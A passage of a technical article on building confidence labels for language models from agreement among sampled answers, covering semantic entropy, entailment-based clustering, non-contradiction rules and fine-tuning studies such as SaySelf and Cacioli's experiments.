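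Word overlap is riskier for comparing samples with each other. "Born in Yorkshire" and "born in Wiltshire" share two words out of three, so they would count as agreeing at a threshold of 0.3.

### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed a rule based on meaning, in which two answers match if each entails the other, meaning that each can be inferred from the other. They applied it using a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model trained to label one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. Their classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model far smaller than the one that wrote the answers. Their program puts the question before each answer, because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a complete statement on its own. The classifier labels the pair in both orders, and the answers match only if both labels are "entailment".

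The program uses these comparisons to group the samples greedily into semantic clusters. The first sample starts a cluster. The program compares each later sample with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster whose first member matches, and starts a new cluster if none matches.

In the Henry I example, "Selby, Yorkshire" entails "Yorkshire", but "Yorkshire" doesn't entail "Selby, Yorkshire", because Henry could have been born elsewhere in the county. The samples therefore form four clusters, of sizes five, two, two and one, and "Yorkshire" again gets 0.5. Unlike string matching, the entailment rule separates these two answers because their content differs, but the extra detail isn't needed to answer the question.

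Comparing every pair among ten samples would take 90 judgements, two for each of the 45 pairs. Greedy clustering usually needs far fewer because most questions produce few clusters. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, ten TriviaQA samples formed 1.9 clusters on average when the model had answered correctly and 3.9 when it had answered wrongly.

Kuhn and colleagues built the clusters in order to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over different meanings. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the word sequences $\mathbf{s}$ in it, and the entropy is then taken over clusters:

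$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{\mathbf{s} \in c} p(\mathbf{s} \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over strings but only 0.33 over meanings, because the two Paris answers form one cluster with a probability of 0.9.

A discrete variant replaces the token probabilities with each cluster's share of the samples, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. For Henry I, the entropy is 1.22 with the four clusters above and 0.80 if the two forms of Yorkshire are in the same cluster.

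Semantic entropy predicted whether the model's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for a length-adjusted entropy that ignores meaning. Like Lyu and colleagues' entropy-based confidence, it can't serve as the confidence label for a particular answer, but the clusters can supply one. Semantic entropy also doesn't detect errors that the model repeats in every sample.

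A later version of the method appeared in *Nature*. About five samples are usually enough, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a summary by OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers. Researchers still use the original clustering procedure. *SENECA* (2026) uses it to estimate entropy from few samples, and *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) to group steps in solutions to practical problems.

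### Language models and embeddings as judges

A general-purpose language model can replace the NLI classifier. It takes more compute, but OATML found that judging whether two answers share a meaning is generally much easier for a model than answering the original question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) used DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for full-sentence answers.

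Trainers can also show the model all the samples at once and ask it to group them. *How Aligned are Human Chart Takeaways and LLM Predictions?* (2024) had GPT-4 group statements about what bar charts show. Over ten sets of statements, the number of groups it formed correlated well with the number a person formed ($r^2 = 0.83$). That is weak evidence for using the method to make labels, because two groupings can have the same number of groups but different answers in each. For example, merging the two forms of Yorkshire in the four answers about Henry I leaves three groups, but so does merging Normandy with Wiltshire.

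The judge's instruction affects the label as much as the choice of judge model does. A judge asked whether two answers name the same county should group "Selby, Yorkshire" with "Yorkshire", which gives a label of 0.7. A judge that follows an instruction to require strict entailment in both directions will separate them, which gives a label of 0.5. Trainers therefore need to use the same judge prompt for the whole dataset, as they do with the sampling settings.

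Comparing answers by embedding distance avoids pairwise judgements by a classifier or language model. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar content close together, and a clustering program groups answers within a chosen distance. However, similar answers need not be equivalent. "Yorkshire" and "Wiltshire" could lie close together because both are English counties, although at most one of them is right.

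### Counting answers that don't conflict

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue that two-way entailment is too strict for this purpose. In their example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born sometimes answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" and sometimes "Hawaii". Two-way entailment gives the model low confidence even though these answers are compatible. Yona and colleagues note that modern models often add details nobody asked for.

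They count a sample as support unless it contradicts the answer. With $k$ samples whose assertions are $A_1, \dots, A_k$, the confidence in an assertion $A$ is

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\bigl[A \text{ contradicts } A_i\bigr].$$

The researchers draw 20 samples per question. A judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra, first extracts the assertion from each response, so that "I think he was born in 1961" becomes "He was born in 1961". It then checks each pair for contradiction. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores computed from the researchers' own judgements. The judge therefore ranked the answers much as the researchers did, but the correlation would be just as high if all the judge's scores were ten points too high.

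Yona and colleagues use the rule to measure faithfulness, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its agreement rate. People training models have since also used it to build training data. In the Henry I example, the two forms of "Yorkshire" don't contradict each other, so "Yorkshire" gets 0.7.

The rule is less convincing for other answers. The table shows the label each rule would give to five possible answers, including "somewhere in England", which is not among the ten samples. The third column of labels uses a one-way rule, which counts a sample as support if it entails the answer.

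| Answer in the training example | Exact text | Two-way entailment | Sample entails answer | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Selby, Yorkshire | 20% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Normandy | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wiltshire | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Somewhere in England | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The non-contradiction rule would teach the model to write "Selby, Yorkshire, 70% confident", although only two samples in ten mention Selby. The five samples that say only "Yorkshire" are compatible with Selby but don't support it. The one-way rule handles this case better because it gives the county 70% and the town 20%. The claim-by-claim counting in *Atomic Calibration* is similar, since it also requires a sample to support a claim.

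A vague answer such as "somewhere in England" can reasonably get 80%, because it is more likely to be true than a specific one. But vague samples can also inflate the confidence given to specific answers. Suppose a model answers "Yorkshire" four times, "Wiltshire" three times and "somewhere in England" three times. The non-contradiction rule counts the vague samples toward both counties, so Yorkshire gets 0.7 and Wiltshire gets 0.6. These add up to 1.3, although at most one of the two answers can be right. Under the one-way rule, they get 0.4 and 0.3.

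"I don't know" does not contradict any other answer, so a model that refused to answer nine times out of ten would appear certain of its tenth answer. Trainers have to remove refusals before measuring agreement, or count them as disagreement. Yona and colleagues leave out the questions a model declines to answer, which were about 1% with a plain prompt and 10% with a prompt that asked the model to express uncertainty.

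### Clusters that depend on the order

Sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier doesn't guarantee this, because it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The clusters can then depend on which sample comes first.

Suppose a model's ten sampled answers for the date of a bridge are "1901" four times, "about 1900" twice and "1899" four times, and the classifier matches "about 1900" with either year but doesn't match the two years with each other. If "about 1900" is the first sample, every other sample joins its cluster and the modal answer has a share of 1.0. If "1901" is first, "about 1900" joins its cluster, "1899" starts a second one, and the modal share is 0.6, even though the model is the same.

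Kuhn and colleagues inspected their outputs and found that most cases were clear-cut, so this rarely made a noticeable difference. Trainers who label a particular answer can avoid the problem by comparing that answer directly with each sample. In the bridge example, "1901" then gets a label of 0.6 regardless of order. Direct comparison also requires judging fewer pairs in the worst case, ten instead of 45. Trainers who want the modal answer still need clusters to find it, but they can then compute its label by direct comparison.

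### False merges, false splits and long answers

A judge can also merge answers whose difference matters to the question. OATML describes a system that treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The right answer is the brain, which is only part of the central nervous system. If six of ten samples gave one answer and four gave the other, this merge would raise their confidence labels from 60% and 40% to 100%.

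OATML also gives an example of the opposite error. The program separated answers that gave an exact date from answers that gave only the year, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers could all have been compatible. This is the Selby problem, which affects any question that can be answered at several levels of detail.

Long answers make both errors more common. Suppose an answer contains five claims, and a new sample repeats each one independently with probability 0.9. Two-way entailment requires all five to match, which happens only 59% of the time. With ten claims, this falls to 35%, and the label for the whole answer then mostly reflects its length.

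For sentence-length answers, the *Nature* version relaxed the test to what OATML calls "non-defeating" entailment. One rule of this kind accepts a pair if at least one answer entails the other and neither contradicts the other. It would group "Selby, Yorkshire" with "Yorkshire" but not with "I don't know", which neither entails a place nor follows from one. The rule isn't transitive, since "somewhere in England" would match both "Yorkshire" and "Wiltshire", which don't match each other.

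Relaxing the rule doesn't help when some claims in a paragraph stay the same across samples and others vary. For such a paragraph, the *Nature* method extracts its specific claims, generates questions that each claim could answer, and samples new answers to those questions. A trainer could use the same steps to give each claim its own label, but this would require many more samples.

### How well the rules match human judgement

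Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each dataset by hand and found that, at ordinary sampling temperatures, two-way entailment correctly identified whether answers had the same meaning 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy fell to 61% on 100 hand-labelled cases, because many of the model's answers had become nonsensical strings of words from the passage. High temperatures therefore affect the confidence labels by making answers both more varied and harder to match.

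McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several methods on the same answers. They wrote 131 questions with the help of GPT-4-turbo, each with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. The table gives the results for questions on which the person found at least two meanings:

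| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, NLI classifier | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Two-way entailment, language model | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, distance chosen by the program | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

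Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the person both grouped together or both kept apart. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only pairs that were grouped together. It combines the share of the method's pairs that the person also grouped together with the share of the person's pairs that the method also grouped together. Normalized mutual information measures how much information one grouping gives about the other. All three equal 1 when the groupings are identical.

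The NLI classifier did about as well as the language model, and McCabe and colleagues used it for the rest of their study because it costs less. Embeddings with a well-chosen distance limit came close to both, but raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 cut pairwise agreement from 0.82 to 0.66, so a team without hand-labelled answers could easily choose a bad limit. The test used only one annotator and one answering model, and answers are probably harder to group when a question has many correct ones than in ordinary trivia.

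If the answer is one of ten samples, its label depends on nine comparisons. Even at a pairwise agreement of 0.85, between one and two of the nine would be wrong on average. Two errors in the same direction move the label by 22 points, though opposite errors cancel. At the 92.7% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues measured on trivia, the average is about two wrong comparisons for every three labels.

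OATML strongly recommends checking real examples before using a judge. For its check, *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* had three people judge 55 pairs for entailment and used the majority verdict as the standard. The standard error of a measured accuracy near 90% is about four percentage points with 55 pairs and under two with 300. A check with 55 pairs could therefore catch a judge that fails badly but couldn't reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%.

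### Meanings that ten samples miss

Even a perfect judge can only group the answers the model gave. McCabe and colleagues use "semantic alphabet size" to mean the number of different meanings a model could produce for a question, and they show that ten samples often miss some of them. To illustrate this, they assume that the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is one third as likely, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 0.09, so ten samples miss it about 40% of the time.

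Missing meanings make the model look less uncertain than it is. In tests of five models with up to 12 billion parameters, discrete semantic entropy from ten samples was lower on average than the value from 100 samples. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number they saw only once. If $n$ samples contain $k$ meanings, of which $f_1$ occur exactly once, the estimated total is

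$$\widehat{|S|} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

With the two forms of Yorkshire counted as one meaning, the ten samples for Henry I contain three meanings, and one of them, Wiltshire, occurs once. The estimated number of meanings is 30/9, or about 3.3. McCabe and colleagues combine this formula with a second estimate that uses the classifier's entailment probabilities, so that a doubtful pair of answers counts as a partial match. The correction helped most on biomedical questions, many of which have several right answers. On these questions, the mean squared error of the entropy fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. The estimated number of meanings was also better than semantic entropy at flagging wrong answers.

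Mistakes in matching can undo the correction. If the judge treats the two forms of Yorkshire as different meanings, and does the same with the two Normandy answers, there are five apparent meanings, three of which occur once. The formula then gives an estimate of about 7.1 meanings. McCabe and colleagues warn that such false splits can raise semantic entropy, whereas missing meanings bias it downward.

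Missing rare meanings when sampling affects an agreement label less than it affects entropy. When trainers compare an answer with fresh samples, the share that match equals, on average, the model's true rate of agreement with that answer. Trainers need to judge each comparison correctly, but they don't need to know every possible meaning to label one answer.

### One label and the average result

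The choice of rule often makes little difference to average results. Kuhn and colleagues regraded the same answers with four rules for matching the reference answer. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.828 and 0.835, even though measured accuracy varied by 11 percentage points. On CoQA, which has longer answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.77 under three of the rules and fell to 0.67 under exact matching.

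Similarly, McCabe and colleagues found that weighting clusters by token probabilities gave almost the same distribution over meanings as counting the samples in each, so trainers lose little by counting.

These results are limited evidence about training labels, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a strict rule lowers labels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 by 0.2 each, the AUROC does not change, but a model trained on the lower labels would learn to state 20 points less confidence. A strict rule is also unlikely to lower every label equally. It does not change the labels for yes-or-no questions, but it lowers those for places and dates, which a model can give in more or less detail. The model could therefore learn to be less confident about places and dates only because the wording of its answers varies.

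The rule for matching samples also has to fit the rule for marking answers correct. Suppose the dataset gives Yorkshire as the reference answer, and its grader accepts "Selby, Yorkshire" because it names the right county. Seven of the ten samples are then correct. With strict entailment, the label for "Yorkshire" is 50% while the sampled accuracy is 70%, so the model seems underconfident by 20 points. The gap comes from using a strict rule for agreement and a lenient one for correctness. Using the same rule for both removes the gap, and any difference that remains on other questions reflects the model's behaviour and sampling error.

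## Turning agreement rates into training examples

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and the target text that the model should learn to write after it. For Henry I, the prompt could be the question plus a request for a short answer and a percentage confidence, with "Yorkshire, 70% confident" as the target. Training raises the probability of the target one token at a time by reducing a loss,

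$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target, and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that token given everything before it. The weight $w_t$ sets how much the token counts. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every target token a weight of 1. If trainers set the weights of the answer tokens to 0, the model practises only writing "70%" once "Yorkshire" is already in place.

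The weights therefore determine whether an example teaches the model an answer as well as a confidence. If it teaches both, the trainers' choice of sampled answer for the target also matters.

### Which answer goes into the target

The smallest dataset has one example per question, which pairs the model's most common answer with its agreement label. If the answer tokens get full weight in the loss, training also makes the model more likely to give that answer. In the invented example, the model answers "Yorkshire" 70% of the time. Training on "Yorkshire" as the only target pushes that probability towards 100%, so a thoroughly trained model would give that answer every time while still stating the 70% confidence measured before training.

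This shift amounts to building a majority vote into the model, which helps only if the majority is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Training on the modal answer, which is wrong here, pushes the accuracy of its sampled answers to that question from 40% towards zero. Greedy answers would change less, because greedy decoding usually picks the modal answer already.

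Trainers can instead make an example from every sample. The Henry I question then yields seven examples of "Yorkshire, 70% confident", two of "Normandy, 20% confident" and one of "Wiltshire, 10% confident". (Leave-one-out counting gives 67%, 11% and 0%.) The loss is lowest when the model reproduces these proportions, so training doesn't favour any answer. It also teaches the model to state different confidence for different answers to the same question. The dataset becomes ten times as large, but using one randomly chosen sample per question would keep it at the original size and preserve the proportions on average.

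### SaySelf and the reference answer

An early pipeline put neither the modal answer nor a random sample in the target, but a correct one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. For each question they sampled 100 reasoning chains with answers at a temperature of 1.2. An embedding model grouped similar chains, and the program kept one random response from each group. It then checked these responses against the reference answer. If none was correct, it dropped the question. Otherwise the correct response became the target, with a confidence from 1 to 10 of

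$$c = \text{round}\left(10 \cdot \frac{S_c}{N}\right),$$

where $S_c$ is the size of the correct response's group and $N$ is 100.

The target also contained a written account of the model's uncertainty. GPT-4 compared the kept responses and described, in one to three first-person sentences, where their facts conflicted. GPT-4's prompt includes an example with the question "Sky High starred the actress who is married to which actor?" The correct response, which names Kelly Preston as the actress, has a 6% share, while one naming Kristen Bell has 33% and one naming Kelly Clarkson 17%. The sample account expresses uncertainty about the actress and gives Bell a high probability. By the formula, the target for this example would contain the answer based on Preston, then this account, then a confidence of 1 out of 10.

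The label therefore depends on the reference answer, which determines which group to count, although the counting itself doesn't require it. If all the correct responses are in one group, the label is the sampled accuracy rounded to the nearest tenth. The reference answer also determines which questions stay in the dataset. The planet question would drop out because none of its ten samples gave Mercury.

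Since every answer in this dataset is correct, a calibrated label would be 100% throughout. The labels instead record how often the model finds the right answer, while training on that answer makes the model find it more often. Xu and colleagues observe that supervised training of this kind tends to make confidence too uniform, with correct answers getting too little and wrong ones too much. They followed it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards them. The reward was

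$$R = 1 - 2(z - c)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.58 on average and stating 1 earns 0.4, so honest confidence pays best. However, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns the same reward as a right answer with full confidence, so the formula by itself gives no reason to prefer right answers. In practice, accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (37.1% before this stage and 35.9% after it).

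Reinforcement learning raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.652 to 0.716, and also raised it on the five other test sets. The written accounts seem to have mattered more, since a version without them scored 0.493, no better than chance. They come before the confidence in the training target, so the model names the rival answers first. Later experiments nevertheless got good discrimination without them. The calibration errors in *SaySelf* aren't comparable with other papers' ECE, because they average the gap between confidence and outcome over individual answers. By that formula, a model that states 50% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right has an error of 0.5, while its ECE is zero.

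### Training only on the confidence tokens

Jang and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each of about 750 arithmetic questions from GSM8K. They labeled each solution with the fraction of the ten that were correct, rather than the fraction that agreed, so right and wrong solutions to the same question had the same label. They excluded the answer from the training loss.

The models were Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each generated its reasoning and answer, then received a further instruction to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. The loss was computed only on the score and the tags around it. Training used LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (science questions) were not in the training data.

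| Test set and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 | 227 → 289 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 | 250 → 292 |
| MATH-500, Llama | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.496 → 0.630 | 417 → 559 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.599 → 0.603 | 445 → 478 |
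| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.539 → 0.726 | 211 → 293 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.541 → 0.616 | 106 → 115 |

Calibration improved in all six cases, but a control with random labels shows that a low ECE proves little. On GSM8K, Llama's ECE was only 0.05 higher after training on random labels than after training on real ones. Random labels therefore lowered ECE from the untrained model's 0.207 to about 0.11, roughly two-thirds of the way to the 0.057 reached with real labels. Random labels contain no information about which questions are hard, but training on them can stop a model from stating near-maximum confidence every time, which alone lowers ECE. The rise in AUROC from 0.506 to 0.813 is better evidence that Llama learned something about its own errors from the real labels. Compared with real labels, random labels also reduced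 accuracy by 2.1 points and length by 49 tokens.

The longer answers were unexpected, since no training example rewarded longer reasoning. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, found explicit self-checking in 20% of the trained Llama's GSM8K answers, compared with under 1.5% before training. The model wrote phrases such as "let me double-check", mostly in answers where it went on to state low confidence. In the lowest confidence band, its answers were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's. Because the confidence score comes after the reasoning, a long solution with visible difficulties might itself cause a low score. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking for the score before the reasoning. The calibration curve was broadly similar, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Some low-confidence answers also got stuck in repetitive loops, so not all the extra text was useful.

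The stated confidence also helped decide when to try again. On the 226 GSM8K questions where Llama's confidence was about 30 or lower, a prompt to try a different approach raised accuracy by 21 to 56 percentage points, depending on the confidence band. This added roughly 106 correct answers, raising accuracy on the whole test set by eight points. A second attempt without that prompt might have produced part of the gain.

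Leaving the answer out of the loss can still change the model's answers, because the same weights produce the answer and the score. Here accuracy rose, but it can also fall. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in a similar way. Instead of agreement labels, their main method uses the average of a question's sampled accuracy and the correctness of the particular response, but their comparison of losses applies to any label. When the loss covered only the confidence, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks fell from 59.3% to 43.6%.

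Putting the reasoning and the answer back into the loss restored accuracy to 58.5%, but with an ordinary loss the model's stated confidence was still poor (ECE 0.277, AUROC 0.617). The confidence score is only a few tokens long, while the reasoning can run to thousands, so the score hardly affects the total loss. Giving the score the same total weight as the reasoning and answer combined improved ECE to 0.169 and AUROC to 0.767 at the same accuracy. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had the same problem with a 14-billion-parameter model and gave the tokens of the final score extra weight. Without the extra weight, ECE on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.113 to 0.129.

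### Confidence before or after the answer

If the confidence comes after the answer, it can depend on the answer. The model can learn to write 70% after "Yorkshire" and 20% after "Normandy". If the confidence comes first, the model learns from the ten Henry I examples to begin with "70%" seven times in ten, "20%" twice and "10%" once. The answer then depends on the number, because the model has learnt to continue with "Normandy" after writing "20%". When users sample from such a model, it may happen to pick a low number and then give a worse answer.

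Jang and colleagues found that moving the confidence request ahead of the reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K below that of the untrained model. The drop was sharpest without a KL penalty, an extra loss term that keeps the model's probabilities for its reasoning and answer close to their original values. With the request after the answer, training worked without the penalty. The published template for the early request still puts the score last, so the harm may come partly from the request being present while the model reasons. Training collapsed when the request was removed and the model had to write a bare number after its answer.

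Models that reason at length often mention a confidence in their reasoning as well as in their final answer, so one response can contain two numbers. Xi and colleagues give a real example in which the question was about the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The model's reasoning settled on York "around 85%", and its final line repeated York and 85, though the right answer is Glasgow. A classifier applied to the model's activations produced a new label of 66, and the program replaced both numbers with it. A judge model then rejected examples whose wording no longer fitted the score, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.

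Relabelling the reasoning prevents contradictions between the confidence stated there and the final score. About 22% of responses stated a confidence during the reasoning. Xi and colleagues trained a model with the ConfTuner penalty, which applies only to the final score, and the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of such responses. After training on relabelled reasoning, they differed by that much in only 0.1%.

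### Why low-confidence examples have to stay

When the loss covers answers as well as confidence, trainers may want to remove wrong answers so the model doesn't learn them. Cacioli tried this in a preregistered experiment with Gemma 3 4B. Each of 2,000 trivia questions got a confidence label based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training target paired this label with the most common answer, and the loss covered both. Cacioli planned to keep only the questions whose most common answer was correct.

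The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model had never answered correctly. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had the label 95%, so the model could reduce its loss by writing 95% every time. After training, it gave near-maximum confidence on 98.4% of 1,000 test questions. The result was a failure under the registered rules, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

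Cacioli then trained again on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The paper's paired comparison puts the gain at 0.168, less than the 0.220 difference between the two scores, though its 95% interval (0.132 to 0.203) is well above zero. The new AUROC also beats the 0.701 from the uncertainty in the model's first-token probabilities, which likewise takes only one pass. This run is exploratory because Cacioli changed the design after seeing the first result and used one model and one random seed.

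A control trained on the same answers with shuffled labels scored 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the improvement. Both runs reached about the same training loss, so the model had memorised the shuffled labels as thoroughly as the real ones, but only the real labels helped on new questions. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a model has learnt to judge its answers.

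The model learnt only two confidence levels. It stated 5% on 494 test questions and 95% on 498, and was right on 22.3% and 77.1% of them respectively, giving an ECE of about 0.18. Because 84.6% of the labels were at one extreme or the other, training did little to teach it the values in between. Wang and colleagues had a similar imbalance and drew an equal number of examples for each label value. The share of answers with extreme confidence fell from 76% to 14%, but ECE improved only from 0.164 to 0.142, and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.817 to 0.799.

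Accuracy in the second run was 49.7%, almost the same as in the first. The first run used only questions with correct modal answers, so the wrong answers in the second run's training examples can't be the main reason for the drop in accuracy. The fine-tuning itself apparently disturbed the model's recall. Some labels also didn't fit the answers they were paired with. On 164 questions the modal answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, so a false answer got a label of 15% or more. An agreement label would have fit the answer but could have been much higher.

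On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. Two thousand trivia examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much. Among the possible explanations, Cacioli lists a change in the format of the model's replies, to a letter followed by the text of the option. The shuffled control doesn't show which explanation is right, because a program could read an answer in only 66 of its 498 replies.

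The 0.999 that Cacioli reports for ten-sample "self-consistency" is close to circular, because it is based on how many of the ten samples are correct according to the answer key. Most questions had ten correct samples or none, so this count was almost certain to predict whether another answer from the same model would be correct. Cacioli compares the 0.999 with the trained model's 0.774 and describes the difference as a loss from compressing ten samples into one pass. The fair comparison for 0.774 would be the share of samples that agree with the model's greedy answer.

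### Agreement labels against sampled accuracy

Xu, Jang and Cacioli all used an answer key to make their labels. A comparison by Wang and colleagues seems to support that choice, but it is weak evidence about how agreement labels perform on an ordinary mix of right and wrong answers. They trained Qwen3 on sampled accuracy and, separately, on labels in the style of *SaySelf*, which use the share of ten responses in the same group. On mathematics, sampled accuracy did better, with an AUROC of 0.735 and a Brier score of 0.192, against 0.577 and 0.394 for the *SaySelf* labels. However, the *SaySelf* version trained only on correct answers, with labels that averaged about 42%, and for half as many steps.

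Xi and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which only the confidence labels differed. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and kept one response per question, for a total of 10,000. One version of the training set labelled each response with the share of samples that gave the same answer, and another with the share that were correct. The table compares the trained models with the original reasoning models on TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, and on average across three other sets of factual questions.

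| Model and label | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, original | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3 14B, sampled accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3 14B, agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Ministral 3 8B, original | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Ministral 3 8B, sampled accuracy | 0.123 | 0.826 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
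| Ministral 3 8B, agreement | 0.052 | 0.809 | 0.169 | 0.722 |

Agreement labels did about as well as sampled accuracy on Qwen3. On Ministral they gave clearly better calibration and slightly worse discrimination, possibly because sampled accuracy gives a rare wrong answer the same label as the right answer to the same question, whereas agreement gives it a lower one. The experiment tests only the choice of label. It doesn't show that the whole procedure works without an answer key, because the 10,000 responses were selected using known answers.

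Neither label made the models well calibrated on the other datasets, whose questions were much harder. Both models answered fewer than 30% of them correctly, compared with about 70% to 75% on TriviaQA. The models had learnt to lower their confidence, but not by enough.

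## Training a model to report raw agreement

Xi and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, judged agreement labels by how well the trained model's confidence matched its accuracy. Other researchers want the model to report how much its own answers vary, whether or not those answers are right. They can train it on raw labels, which are agreement labels they haven't adjusted using known answers. If the training works, the model's stated confidence will match its agreement rate more closely.

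### The case for reporting agreement

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that reporting raw agreement gives hedges a clear meaning. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. Trainers can check such a report without an answer key by comparing the model's wording with its own samples.

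The main alternative to hedging is to have the model decline to answer whenever it might be wrong. This works well only if the model's confidence sharply separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias find that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that cutting its errors to 5% required withholding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. A model that hedges can give all these answers and mark the doubtful ones.

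Models that haven't been trained to report agreement seldom hedge their wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge, and the strength of the hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. The study did not measure agreement, so some of the unhedged errors may have been answers that the model would repeat every time, and these would count as faithful.

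### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues score faithfulness by comparing two numbers for each claim in a response. The decisiveness $D$ is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by how the response words it. The confidence $C$ is the share of samples that don't contradict the claim. For a response with $n$ claims, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|.$$

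In an example from Yona and colleagues, a response states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, but hedges when it gives his birth year as 1961. Suppose a reader would give the first claim a 100% chance of being true and the second 60%, while all the samples are consistent with the first and 90% with the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, so the score is 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85. The response loses points for hedging too much, and it would lose the same amount for sounding 30 points too sure.

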